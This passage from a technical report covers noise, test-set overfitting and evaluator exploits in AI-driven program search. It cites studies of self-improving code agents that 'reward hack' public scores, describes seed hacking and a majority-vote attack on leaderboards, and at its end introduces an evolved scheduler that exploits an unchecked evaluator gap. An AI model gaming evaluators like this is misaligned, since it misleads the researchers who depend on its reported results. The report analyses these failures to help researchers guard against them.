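At least one kept edit improved the score only by chance. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the last improvement in the project's published plot was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The seed determines the random numbers used in training, and there is no reason for 137 to be better in general. adlrocha also reports in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session did not replicate in the next.

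Some misleading scores had causes other than noise. In the run that O'Reilly describes, a code-formatting tool kept changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent saved its file. The scores remained plausible, and the user noticed only when improvements stopped and he read the logs. Repeating each experiment wouldn't have exposed the problem, because every repeat would have used the wrong learning rate.

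Even so, at least some of Karpathy's 20 changes were probably real improvements, because together they also sped up the training of a larger, 24-layer model. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, which Fortune (2026) reports as an 11% improvement.

This is stronger evidence than the 20 kept scores because the search didn't use the larger model's results to choose the edits. Let $Q+\varepsilon_1$ be the measured gain of an edit during the search, and $Q'+\varepsilon_2$ its measured gain on the larger model, where $Q'$ is the true gain there. The search kept edits with a high $Q+\varepsilon_1$, so their average $\varepsilon_1$ is positive. But $\varepsilon_2$ is fresh noise with mean zero, so

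$$\mathbb{E}[Q'+\varepsilon_2\mid \text{kept}]=\mathbb{E}[Q'\mid \text{kept}].$$

The new measurement can still be wrong, but selection during the search does not bias it upwards. For example, a seed that happened to suit the small model is no more likely than any other to suit the larger one.

The larger model also had a different target, the leaderboard for nanochat, which is the training code that autoresearch is based on. The leaderboard records how long a model takes to pass GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined measure over many language tasks. An edit that only suited the search's validation text would be less likely to shorten that time.

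However, the larger run tested the changes together, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. Five useful edits and 15 useless ones could give the same 11%. According to the leaderboard instructions, CORE can also be noisy, and a single timed run doesn't show how much the time varies between runs. An 11% drop would be convincing if the time typically varied by 2%, but not if it varied by 10%.

Karpathy later reported on Hacker News that a second round, which included changes to the model's architecture, brought the time down to 1.65 hours. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. METR (2026), which studies how much AI agents can speed up AI research, lists the nanochat speedups among its anecdotes. That seems fair, because the improvement is probably real but its exact size and causes are uncertain.

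### Why one run can't rank two search methods

Even with an exact evaluator, chance affects comparisons between search methods, because the same method can find different programs each time it runs. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the 26-circle problem three times with a prompt full of expert hints and three times with a minimal prompt. ShinkaEvolve found the same best packing in all three runs with hints and in one of the three without. Even if the hints made no difference, four successes in six runs would split 3–1 in their favour one time in five.

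Oved and colleagues studied this at a larger scale by comparing OpenEvolve with EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule, and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. They ran each method with 40 seeds for 200 iterations on each of five tasks, using the same model and evaluator. They then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any smaller number of seeds or iterations.

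On Cloudcast, where a program plans how to send data through cloud networks cheaply, the results were as follows (in thousandths, higher is better):

| Method | Expected score, one seed | Best score, 40 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX ranks last with one seed and first with 40. It also overtakes AdaEvolve on a geometry problem about placing points in a triangle. The order changes on a transaction-scheduling task too, but some programs there exploited a gap in the evaluator. The order stays the same in circle packing, and AdaEvolve leads in both cases on PRISM, a task about scheduling work for language models.

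The one-seed column measures how good a typical run is, and the other column measures how good the best of many runs is. A method whose results vary widely gains more from extra seeds. The reversal isn't simply due to one unlucky run, because the one-seed column averages all 40 runs. None of this comes from noisy scores, because Cloudcast's evaluator is deterministic.

As a rough calculation, if results were normally distributed, the best of 40 runs would be 2.16 standard deviations above the average. The Cloudcast scores would then imply a standard deviation of 0.29 for EvoX and 0.04 for AdaEvolve, and EvoX's best score would overtake AdaEvolve's at about six seeds. If a researcher ran each method once, EvoX would win about one time in seven, and the researcher might then conclude that its typical run was better too.

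The 40-seed ranking is also less certain than it looks. Each score in the last column comes from a single run, the best of 40. One lucky seed may have put EvoX first, and another 40 seeds could produce a different order. Oved and colleagues estimate how often a smaller budget gives the wrong ranking, but they treat the full-budget ranking as correct, so this estimate can't reveal errors in it. They do plot the results without the best seeds, because a few lucky ones can hide the typical trend.

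Which column matters depends on how many runs the user can do. Someone who can run 40 seeds and keep the best program may prefer EvoX for Cloudcast, since a program found by luck is still good if the evaluator is exact. A user who can do only one run should prefer AdaEvolve.

Readers can't tell real improvement from noise in many published comparisons. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each of their nine maths problems, because testing all three methods cost over 70 dollars per problem. A simple baseline that showed the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine. A second ShinkaEvolve run per problem could have changed that count.

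## How can a real gain be told from a lucky one?

A researcher has to measure the noise before judging any gain. Rough comparisons can then eliminate weak candidates, leaving most of the runs for the few that might be worth keeping.

### Rerun the baseline first

The baseline is the program a candidate has to beat, usually the current best. Running it several times with different random seeds gives an estimate of $s$, the standard deviation of the noise.

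The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows why it matters to tell real gains from lucky ones. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to bring its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, down to 3.28 in the shortest time. By May 2026 the record was about 82 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried to beat it.

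On the students' machine, ten runs of the record code took 80.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. The final loss averaged 3.2794, with a standard deviation of 0.00145. The noise in the loss matters more than the noise in the times. When the students cut 30 training steps from the record code, they saved 1.64 seconds and the loss rose by 0.00375. At that rate, one standard deviation of loss corresponds to about 12 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Their improvement on the record was also 0.6 seconds, so one run isn't enough to tell whether a change with an effect that size works.

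Ten runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. With normal noise, the 95% confidence interval goes from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The number of runs a comparison needs grows with $s^2$, so a comparison planned from ten baseline runs could have less than a third of the runs it needs.

### How many runs a comparison takes

The formula used earlier to compare two agents has a general form. To detect a true gain of $d$, each program needs about

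$$n=\frac{2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. Here $z_\alpha$ sets how often a useless change passes the test, and $z_\beta$ sets how often a real gain of size $d$ passes. A search only cares about improvements, so a one-sided test is enough. With a 5% error rate, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and with an 80% chance of detecting the gain (called 80% power), $z_\beta$ is 0.84. If $s$ is 2 points and $d$ is 1 point, each program needs about 50 runs. If $d$ is half a point, each needs about 200.

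This covers one comparison chosen in advance. If a search tests 100 useless candidates this way, five will pass on average. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of candidates. Each test then has an error rate of 0.05%, which raises $z_\alpha$ to 3.29 and the number of runs to about 137 per program. With this stricter threshold but still only 50 runs per program, a true 1-point gain would pass just 21% of the time.

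Testing all 100 candidates to this standard would take 13,700 runs, plus those of the baseline. It takes far fewer runs to pick one winner from rough scores and then test only that winner against the baseline, using new seeds for both. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to the new runs, so about 50 runs of each program are enough again.

This only works if there is one confirmation test. If the researcher keeps testing the next-best candidate after each failure, the chance that at least one of five useless candidates passes is up to 23%. Adding runs until the test passes causes a similar problem. With a two-sided 5% test, checking after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first pass raises the error rate to about 14%.

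When many candidates face the same baseline, extra baseline runs can reduce the total number of runs needed, because every comparison uses them. In the uncorrected example, running the baseline 500 times would cut the runs needed per candidate from 50 to about 26. Testing 100 candidates would then take about 3,100 runs in total instead of 5,050. This works only if conditions stay the same from the first baseline run to the last candidate run.

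### Use the same seeds and inputs for both programs

If an evaluator simulates a shop, a day with unusually many customers will hurt both the old scheduling rule and the new one. Testing both rules on the same simulated days removes much of this shared luck from the difference between their scores. When the two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

$$2s^2(1-\rho).$$

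The number of runs needed is multiplied by the same factor, $1-\rho$. With a correlation of 0.8, the researcher needs about 10 pairs instead of 50 runs per program, or about 12 pairs if they must also estimate the noise from those pairs. Each pair needs its own seed, because ten runs on one seed would share the same luck.

Pairing helps only if the same seed produces similar luck in both programs. It may not if the changed program draws its random numbers in a different order. The same goes for language-model agents, because their runs diverge easily. Both agents can still be tested on the same tasks, which removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison. A few pairs are enough for a rough check of the correlation between paired scores. If it is near zero, the researcher should plan for the full 50 runs.

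The students used an even stricter match to catch bugs. They designed each architecture change to have no effect before training began, so the new model's first output had to match the baseline's bit for bit. Any difference was a sign of a mistake in the code.

### Screen cheaply and re-test the leaders

One run is enough to reject a very bad candidate. The students first ran each idea once, which eliminated about a third of the ideas. One change made training fail completely. Another made training 15% faster but left the loss 0.04 above the target, which is nearly 30 times the standard deviation of the noise. Most of the survivors got eight runs. With eight runs of each program, a gain of one standard deviation is two standard errors above zero, and a one-sided 5% test would detect it about 60% of the time.

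Gideoni and colleagues, whose search for maths-solving scaffolds picked lucky winners, recommend an evaluation cascade, in which every scaffold gets a small first test and the top 20% get a larger one. They estimate that this takes half as much evaluation as giving every scaffold the larger test. For example, with 50 scaffolds, three passes through 30 questions take 4,500 answers, and ten passes for the best ten take another 3,000. The total is 7,500 answers, compared with 15,000 for giving all 50 scaffolds ten passes.

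They suggest at least 300 answers per scaffold in the larger test. Running 30 questions ten times gives 300 answers, but using 300 different questions would also reduce the test-set error.

A cascade can lose good candidates at the first stage. Suppose 49 of the 50 scaffolds are equally good and the other is better by one standard deviation of the first test's noise. The better scaffold has only about a 56% chance of reaching the top ten, rising to about 88% if it is better by two standard deviations. Re-testing a larger share would save more of these scaffolds but require more test runs.

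Keeping the first-stage scores separate helps, because averaging a scaffold's three lucky passes with ten new ones leaves 3/13 of the original luck in the result. Pooling all 13 passes can still make sense for choosing between finalists, since it uses more data. But the reported score should come from passes that played no part in the choice, which excludes the second-stage scores too if the researcher used them to pick the winner.

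### Should the highest average win?

Gideoni and colleagues give an example where the average is misleading. One scaffold always scores 20%. Another scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise, so its average is slightly higher, at 20.8%. Yet the first scaffold scores higher in nine out of ten comparisons.

Its probability of improvement over the other scaffold is therefore 0.9. Someone who will run the scaffold once may prefer it for that reason, but someone who will run it thousands of times and cares about the total should choose by the average.

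To choose from more than two programs, Gideoni and colleagues introduce the probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a program beats one run of every rival, with ties split evenly among the leaders. They estimate it by repeatedly drawing one recorded score at random for each program and counting how often each program wins. More draws make the calculation more exact, but they add no information beyond the recorded runs.

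The probability of dominance can favour erratic programs. Suppose program A always scores 60, and each of three rivals scores 70 with probability 0.4 and 50 otherwise. A has a higher average than any rival (60 against 58) and beats each one 60% of the time. But it beats all three at once only $0.6^3$, or about 22%, of the time, while each rival ranks first about 26% of the time if ties are broken at random. Selecting by probability of dominance would therefore favour a rival over A.

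Gideoni and colleagues used this measure in the cascade that let random sampling match a majority vote, so their result doesn't show how much the cascade and the measure each contributed. The cascade is probably safer to copy, because it reduces noise whichever measure picks the winner.

### Successive halving and racing

Successive halving extends the cascade to several stages. It gives every candidate a few runs, drops the worse half, doubles the number of new runs for each of the rest, and repeats until one candidate is left. Each round uses the same total number of runs because half as many candidates get twice as many runs each.

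Here is a made-up example with eight candidates and $s=2$. The first round has four runs per candidate, the second eight and the third sixteen, for 96 runs in total. The last three columns give each candidate's average measured gain over all its runs so far.

| Candidate | True gain | After 4 runs | After 12 runs | After 28 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| B | 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
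| C | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | |
| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | |
| E | 0 | 0.3 | | |
| F | 0 | −0.2 | | |
| G | 0 | −0.8 | | |
| H | 0 | −1.1 | | |

After the first round, the best candidate ranks third, behind one that has no effect. It survives because the algorithm keeps four candidates, and the extra runs put it ahead. If the researcher had divided the 96 runs equally, each candidate would have had 12, and the standard error of the difference between A and B would have been 0.82 points, compared with 0.53 here.

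Successive halving always drops half the candidates, even when their scores are too close to justify it. Racing drops a candidate only when it is clearly behind the leader. With a threshold of two standard errors of the difference, racing would eliminate only H in the first round above. It uses more runs when candidates are close. Because racing tests the candidates again after each round, it needs a stricter threshold than a single test would to keep the overall risk of dropping the best candidate low.

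Both methods assume that an early score is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the final one. That assumption can fail if each round gives candidates more training time instead of more runs. In the speedrun, djdumpling found that the last 200 steps almost entirely determine whether a model reaches the target. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents competing in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. One agent, OpenAI's Codex, sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, though much of the late improvement tends to happen during that fall. Repeating these short runs would have made the early scores more precise without showing how the full runs would end.

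### What a speedrun record has to prove

As of October 2025, the rules of the *Modded-NanoGPT* speedrun (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) required contestants to submit enough runs to show at $p<0.01$ that their code's average loss was no higher than 3.28, so one lucky run was not enough. The threshold means that results this good would occur less than 1% of the time if the true average were above 3.28.

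The rule doesn't fix the number of runs, because the number needed depends on how far the code's average loss is below the target. The students' final version averaged a loss of 3.27865 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.00105, which passes comfortably. The old record code averaged 3.27941 on the same machine, and its ten runs would not have passed. Its loss varied more and was closer to the target, so it would have needed more than 30 runs.

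djdumpling gives a p-value of 0.0014 next to the new code's 0.00076 improvement in loss over the old code. From the reported averages and standard deviations, the one-sided p-value for that improvement is actually about 0.1. The 0.0014 matches the test in the rules, which compares the new loss with 3.28. This doesn't undermine the record, because the new code only has to reach the target in less time. It was 0.55 seconds faster on the students' machine, more than seven standard errors. The students tried about two dozen ideas, but even a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests would only raise 0.0014 to 0.034.

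The rules waive the statistical test for changes that only make the same computation run faster, since these shouldn't affect the loss. That exception let a small error through. A contestant's tests later showed that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had an average loss of 3.281. Jordan thinks the cause was probably his adjustment of some rounding constants while re-timing record 21 with newer software. He had expected the loss to improve slightly if it changed at all.

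Jordan and colleagues let the four records stand because the fault was probably in the shared code. If the noise was about as large as the students measured in 2026, a single run could not have revealed a rise of 0.001, but about a dozen reruns of the baseline probably would have.

In the version of the contest that counts steps, Prime Intellect let Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code do about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The contest requires results to clear a "statistical noise floor" to prevent seed hacking, which is trying many seeds and submitting a lucky one. The luckiest of 10,000 runs of identical code would be about 3.9 standard deviations better than average. Claude's best validated recipe needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

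Prime Intellect also had the agents remove one component at a time from their recipes and test what was left. In Claude's last session, an especially thorough round of these tests found harmful components, and removing them saved about 20 steps, a third of Claude's lead over the human record. Some may have been added because of lucky scores, while others may have helped until later changes made them harmful. Testing only the whole recipe can't find these components, because a recipe can beat the record even with several useless or harmful parts.

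Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later collected 153 agent runs with 18 models and listed the best validated result for each. Kimi K3 appears twice, with 2,930 steps in one agent framework and 2,974 in another. Validation makes it unlikely that either recipe passed because of a lucky seed. But the 44-step gap could come from luck in the search, so it is weak evidence that one framework is better.

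### Handling noise in running times

A program's running time depends on the machine as well as the code. The code behind the old speedrun record took 80.4 seconds on the students' main machine and 85.9 on a rented one, while the official record was about 81.8. The students reran the old code on both machines and found that their new code was faster by 0.55 and 0.69 seconds. If they had compared its time on the rented machine with the official record, it would have looked more than three seconds slower.

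Changes to software and rules also affect measured times. Record 21 originally took 2.933 minutes. After the organisers started counting ten previously untimed steps and banned a slow compiler option, the same record took 2.997 minutes, and newer software raised this to 3.014. Record 22, at 2.990 minutes, beat the re-timed record but was slower than the original time. An automated search that still used 2.933 as the time to beat would have rejected it.

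Several habits reduce timing noise further. An untimed warm-up, which the speedrun uses, keeps one-off start-up delays out of the result. Running the programs in the order old, new, new, old cancels a steady drift in the machine's speed. For code that always does the same work, the fastest of several runs is often a good measure, because interruptions can only slow it down. But the fastest time tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so both programs need the same number of runs. If the program makes random choices, its fastest run may be fast only because those choices were lucky.

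In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked seven combinations of a language model and an agent framework to speed up 12 programs. After hidden tests check that a program's output is still correct, they calculate the speedup by dividing the original running time by the new one. They treat each speedup as a claim about one workload on one machine, and warn that their single-run results are not stable rankings. For example, GPT-5.5 did better in the OpenCode framework than in Codex on 7 of the 11 tasks that both completed. If the two frameworks were equally good, OpenCode would still win at least 7 of the 11 about 27% of the time.

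### When repeated tests aren't worth it

Every repeated run uses up a run that could have tested a new idea. In the earlier example, with a budget of 100 runs and noise four times the typical real difference, about ten runs per candidate was best. By the same formula, the best number drops to four or five when the noise is twice the typical real difference, and to two when they are equal. When the noise is half the typical real difference, it is best to run 100 candidates once each.

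A search doesn't need strong evidence for every choice. If two programs are equally simple and take the same compute to run, picking the one with the higher average is reasonable even when the difference could easily be luck. Requiring $p<0.05$ at every step would reject many small real gains. Stricter tests make more sense before announcing a result, accepting a change that adds complexity, or starting a long series of experiments from a new baseline.

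Precision becomes more important as a program improves, because the remaining gains tend to be smaller. The second speedrun record cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes, a 30% gain that was obvious without statistics. In September 2025, record 38 cut about 0.4 seconds from 149, or 0.3%. At the same relative noise, detecting a gain 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many runs. A search can therefore start with single runs and add repetitions as the gains shrink, though it will then try fewer new ideas per day.

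## When does a search overfit a fixed set of tests?

Repeated runs remove noise but don't correct for an unrepresentative set of tests, so even a perfectly repeatable score can differ from a program's performance on new cases. Suppose an evaluator tests route-planning programs on 100 maps. A search that tries many programs and keeps the highest scorers will favour those that happen to suit these maps, so a program that passes 80% of them may pass only 70% of the maps that users load. Part of the measured gain will then disappear on new maps because the search has overfitted the tests.

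### How far off can the scores be?

The simplest case is a list of candidates that somebody wrote down before seeing any test results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for this case. Suppose there are $k$ candidates and $n$ pass/fail tests, drawn at random from the inputs that matter. For one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its pass rate on the tests is more than $\varepsilon$ away from its true pass rate to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of $k$ candidates is that far off is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this total equal to $p$, the allowed chance of failure, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

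$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/p)}{2n}}.$$

With $p=0.05$, the formula gives these limits in percentage points:

| Candidates | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 23.0 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 29.6 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

The number of tests matters much more than the number of candidates. With 100 tests, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the limit from 23 to 30 points, while going from 100 tests to 10,000 divides the limit by ten. For a thousand candidates, lowering the limit to 1 point would take about 53,000 tests.

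These are worst-case limits. If 1,000 unrelated programs each had a true pass rate of 50%, the highest score on 100 tests would typically be about 16 percentage points above that rate. Programs in an evolutionary search share a lot of code, so they tend to pass and fail the same tests, and the best of them usually gains less from luck.

### Why the guarantee weakens when scores guide the search

In an evolutionary search, the 500th candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, and those scores contain information about the particular tests. The bound therefore has to cover every candidate that the search could have proposed for any sequence of scores. With 100 tests, a score can take 101 values, so ten scores allow about $10^{20}$ different histories, each of which could lead to a different eleventh candidate. With $k = 10^{20}$, the formula gives a limit of about 50 points, which is too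 loose to be useful.

That only shows that the proof no longer works. Blum and Hardt also describe an attack that actually makes the scores go wrong. For example, an exam might have 100 yes/no questions and a random answer key. The attacker submits 1,000 random answer sheets and sees the score of each. They discard every sheet with fewer than 50 correct answers, then fill in a final sheet by majority vote among the remaining sheets on each question.

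The remaining sheets average about 54 correct answers. That is a tiny advantage on any one question, but it adds up over more than 500 votes, and the final sheet gets about 96 out of 100 when scored against my own key.

The attacker wrote the first 1,000 answer sheets before seeing any scores, so the 23-point limit on error covers them. The last sheet depends on those scores. It would get about 50 on a new exam with a different random key, so its score on this exam is off by 46 points. Using more questions helps, but the same attack on 10,000 questions would still produce an error of about 7 points, three times the limit for sheets written in advance.

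Most searches can't overfit this efficiently, because a program computes its answers and can't choose each one separately. How much a search can overfit depends on what it may change. A search that only tunes three constants has little room to fit individual tests, but one that can add special cases has much more. A language model that combines parts of several high-scoring programs also does something a little like the majority vote, since some of those parts may have raised scores only by luck.

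### What happens on tests the search never saw

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compared the public scores that guided a search with private scores that did not. Three language models tried to improve programs over 100 steps on two benchmarks: KernelBench (where the goal is faster GPU code) and ALE-Bench (programming-contest problems with open-ended scores). The ICLR 2026 listing summarises the study, and Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint it in full in *SpecBench*.

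The public score rose without a private gain in 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimizations. These figures include runs in which the model criticised its own search. Without that step, the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%.

The study calls all these cases reward hacking, but its definition doesn't require the program to exploit anything, so the term also covers ordinary overfitting. On ALE-Bench, the public score came from a limited set of test cases and the private score from the full set. The 46.8% figure is therefore mainly evidence of test-set error.

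KernelBench results are harder to interpret. The public score was the speed of one piece of GPU code on its own, while the private score was the training speed of a whole model using that code. The two scores can differ because of a specification gap, for example if the new code is fast because it no longer supports training. They can also differ because the code accounts for only a small part of training time. If that part is 1%, making the code twice as fast saves only 0.5% overall, which timing noise could easily hide. The study counts any private speedup of 1.0 or less as hacking, so some real but very small improvements could be counted as hacking too.

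On KernelBench, the share of cases with a public gain but no private one grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps find most of the real gains and later ones increasingly exploit the public score. Part of the growth may also arise because longer runs are more likely to have a public gain, which a run needs before it can count as hacking. Every search ran for 100 steps, yet the share reported for the benchmark as a whole is 73.8%, not 57.8%, so the two figures probably count different things.

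More optimization doesn't always make the problem worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that rewrote the code of AI agents and selected them by a numeric grade. Later agents in the lineage hacked less often on 38 kernel tests outside the selection benchmark, but the experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused this.

A gap between public and private scores measures test-set error only if both sets contain the same kind of tests. Zhao and colleagues describe a case where the sets differed. A C compiler written by Claude under human supervision passed 97.8% of 46 visible tests and 83.3% of 299 hidden ones. Most of the gap came from hidden tests with invalid programs that the compiler wrongly accepted. This was a specification gap, because its developers had used a suite of only valid programs, and more tests from that suite would not have revealed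 the fault.

Pelleriti and colleagues provide a cleaner look at overfitting in their EvoTrace dataset, which records 121 evolutionary searches. For ten ALE-Bench problems, they took the program with the best public score and measured how its rating on the contest's private tests had changed since the start of the search. The table counts their results for four frameworks, including GEPA, in which the model writes down lessons from earlier attempts:

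| Framework | Private rating rose | Unchanged | Fell | Largest fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvoX | 0 | 7 | 3 | 45 |
| GEPA | 1 | 6 | 1 | 489 |
| OpenEvolve | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1,995 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1,610 |

Two of the four frameworks, EvoX and OpenEvolve, overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. EvoX lost only 1, 3 and 45 rating points, while OpenEvolve once lost 1,995. EvoX also never gained private points, so its public improvements were mostly useless rather than harmful.

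The share of cases that count as overfitting depends heavily on the definition. The private rating fell in 9 of the 35 cases, or 26%. The ICLR study's definition would also count the 16 cases where the rating didn't change, raising the share to 71%. Some of those 16 programs may have improved too little to change the rating.

ShinkaEvolve's loss of 1,610 points, mentioned earlier, was on the problem ahc024, where OpenEvolve gained 1,606. These results show that a rising public score can accompany either a large real gain or a large loss. They don't show that OpenEvolve generalizes better, because ShinkaEvolve gained 2,194 points on another problem, and with only one result for each framework on each problem, a second run could look very different.

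### Telling the search less about the tests

Revealing less information with each evaluation can limit overfitting. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning contests, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If a new score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the Ladder repeats the previous best score.

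Suppose the margin is 1 point and the best score so far is 62. If a candidate scores 62.6, the evaluator reports 62, the same score it would report for a much worse candidate. If a candidate scores 63.4, it becomes the new best and the evaluator reports 63. The reported score can rise only a limited number of times, so the bound has to cover far fewer possible histories.

With $k$ candidates and $n$ tests, the Ladder keeps the error of the best reported score to roughly $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, however the search uses the scores it sees. If a leaderboard reports every score, the majority-vote attack produces an error that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 10,000 tests and 1,000 candidates, Blum and Hardt's theorem limits the Ladder's error to about 16 points with the best choice of margin, which is higher than the 7-point error the attack produces when every score is reported. But with a million candidates,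 the Ladder's limit rises only to about 19 points, while the error from the attack reaches nearly 50.

The Ladder usually does much better than its worst-case limit. Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on 4,000 hidden labels, using a version of the Ladder whose margin is one standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the previous best. The error stayed within what they would expect from the luckiest of $k$ random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real contest, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had already shown little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder did little harm.

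The keep-if-better rule from earlier resembles the Ladder, but it has no margin. Passing one more test is enough to set a record, so on $n$ tests the best score can rise up to $n$ times. With an effective margin of only one test, the Ladder guarantees nothing.

Running several searches in parallel weakens the guarantee too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant has $M$ accounts, the number of tests the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $M$. By analogy, ten parallel searches that exchange programs but keep separate records could need ten times as many tests. Sharing one record avoids this.

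The Ladder hides the scores of candidates that don't set records, which is its main drawback for evolutionary search. FunSearch, for example, needs those scores to choose among many parents. A search could use one set of tests with full scores to choose parents, and a second set behind the Ladder to decide which program is the best so far.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout method, Thresholdout, that uses an open set and a hidden set in a similar way. It compares a candidate's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, it returns the open score, which reveals only that the two agree. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. Once the budget runs out, no more queries are allowed. A search that rarely overfits can therefore make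 a very large number of queries.

One experiment tested the method on data with nothing to learn. Each of 20,000 examples had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and half of the examples formed the hidden set. The procedure picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves, then combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary hidden set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With 10,000 hidden examples, the standard deviation of a single accuracy measurement is only 0.5 points, so the error was about 26 standard deviations.

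Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, but its answers could be off by up to 4 points because it ignored differences of that size. Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings than their theorem requires, so it doesn't guarantee this result. A 4-point tolerance would also be too coarse to confirm 1-point gains in a search.

A third option is to use a fresh batch of tests in every round of the search. The search then writes each round's candidates before it has any results from that batch, so the bound for fixed candidates applies again. But each batch is smaller. Splitting 10,000 tests over ten rounds leaves 1,000 per round, which raises the limit for 1,000 candidates in total from 2.3 to 7.3 points. With 100 rounds, the limit is back at 23 points.

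Rotating tests is much easier when the evaluator can generate new ones, such as random customer arrivals in a simulated shop. Changing the random seed every round turns the test-set error into noise, which averaging can reduce. The search should rerun the current best program on each new batch. Otherwise an easy batch can make a worse program look better than the current best, as may have happened in McAndrews's search with rotating sets of 25 problems.

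### Does the good record of Kaggle contests carry over?

In practice, people often reuse tests without much harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Participants saw their scores on a public part of the test set throughout the contest, and a private part decided the final ranking. Each contest had at least 1,000 submissions, but public and private scores mostly agreed. Even among the top submissions, the two scores typically differed by less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

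The size of the test sets probably explains much of this. One contest had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. For that many fixed candidates, the limit is 0.5 points. Another contest had 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public examples, which gives a limit of 4.7 points. One of the few contests with a large gap between public and private scores had only 90 public examples, for which the limit is at least 24 points.

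Another exception had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Recordings from the same person are likely to resemble each other, so these 4,000 examples contain much less information than 4,000 independent tests would. The same applies to a search that scores programs on many small variations of a few problems.

Some of the reasons for Kaggle's good record also apply to automated search. Roelofs and colleagues point out that many submissions probably came from similar models, as evolved programs often do. But Kaggle's participants also had separate training data and could submit only so often, whereas an evolutionary search may send every candidate to the same tests. People who only check whether a new submission scores well above their previous best are effectively using the Ladder, as Blum and Hardt note, but a search that keeps every tiny improvement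 is not.

The searches described earlier also used far fewer tests, such as 30 maths questions or 25 programming exercises. Kaggle's record provides little evidence about test sets this small, except that the contest with 90 examples went badly.

Patel and Patel (2026), in *EvoRank*, found both outcomes with the same evolutionary system. They used it to rank hotels for searches on the travel site Expedia, then checked the winners on about 60,000 held-out searches. In the first experiment, the system could change only the formula that the ranking model learns from. It scored each candidate on 1,600 customer searches, and the scores improved steadily. But on the held-out searches, the best evolved formula beat the original by just 0.0002 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, well within chance ($p=0.76$).

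The 95% margin of error for a score on the 1,600 searches was 0.007 to 0.009, while most individual changes to the formula had a true effect of less than 0.005. Patel and Patel call this error noise, but they estimated it by resampling the customer searches, so it is mostly what this report calls test-set error. Scoring on 6,000 searches halved the error and tripled the gain on held-out data. Giving the language model expert knowledge or more detailed feedback did not change that gain.

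In the second experiment, the system could also change the model's inputs and combine several models. The three runs improved their measured scores by 0.014 to 0.018, and about 70% of each gain remained on the held-out searches. The tests were no better than in the first experiment, but larger improvements were available. These results come from only one dataset and two kinds of search, so they don't establish a general threshold. Patel and Patel recommend first building one promising candidate by hand, then starting a search only if that candidate's gain is at least 2.5 times the error in the scores.

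## How do evolved programs score well without doing the task?

An overfitted program still does its task, at least on the cases used to score it, whereas an exploit scores well by taking advantage of something the evaluator doesn't check. Reruns and more tests of the same kind won't reveal an exploit, because they leave the same gap in the specification.

### A scheduler that skips 99 of 100 transactions

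A database has to choose the order in which it runs transactions, such as payments that involve the same accounts. One of the five tasks that Oved and colleagues used asks for a program that orders 100 transactions so that all of them finish as early as possible. The score is

$$\frac{10^6}{1+M},$$

where $M$ is the time the schedule takes. The evaluator checks that a program's list is a valid ordering of the transactions in it, but not that every transaction is there.

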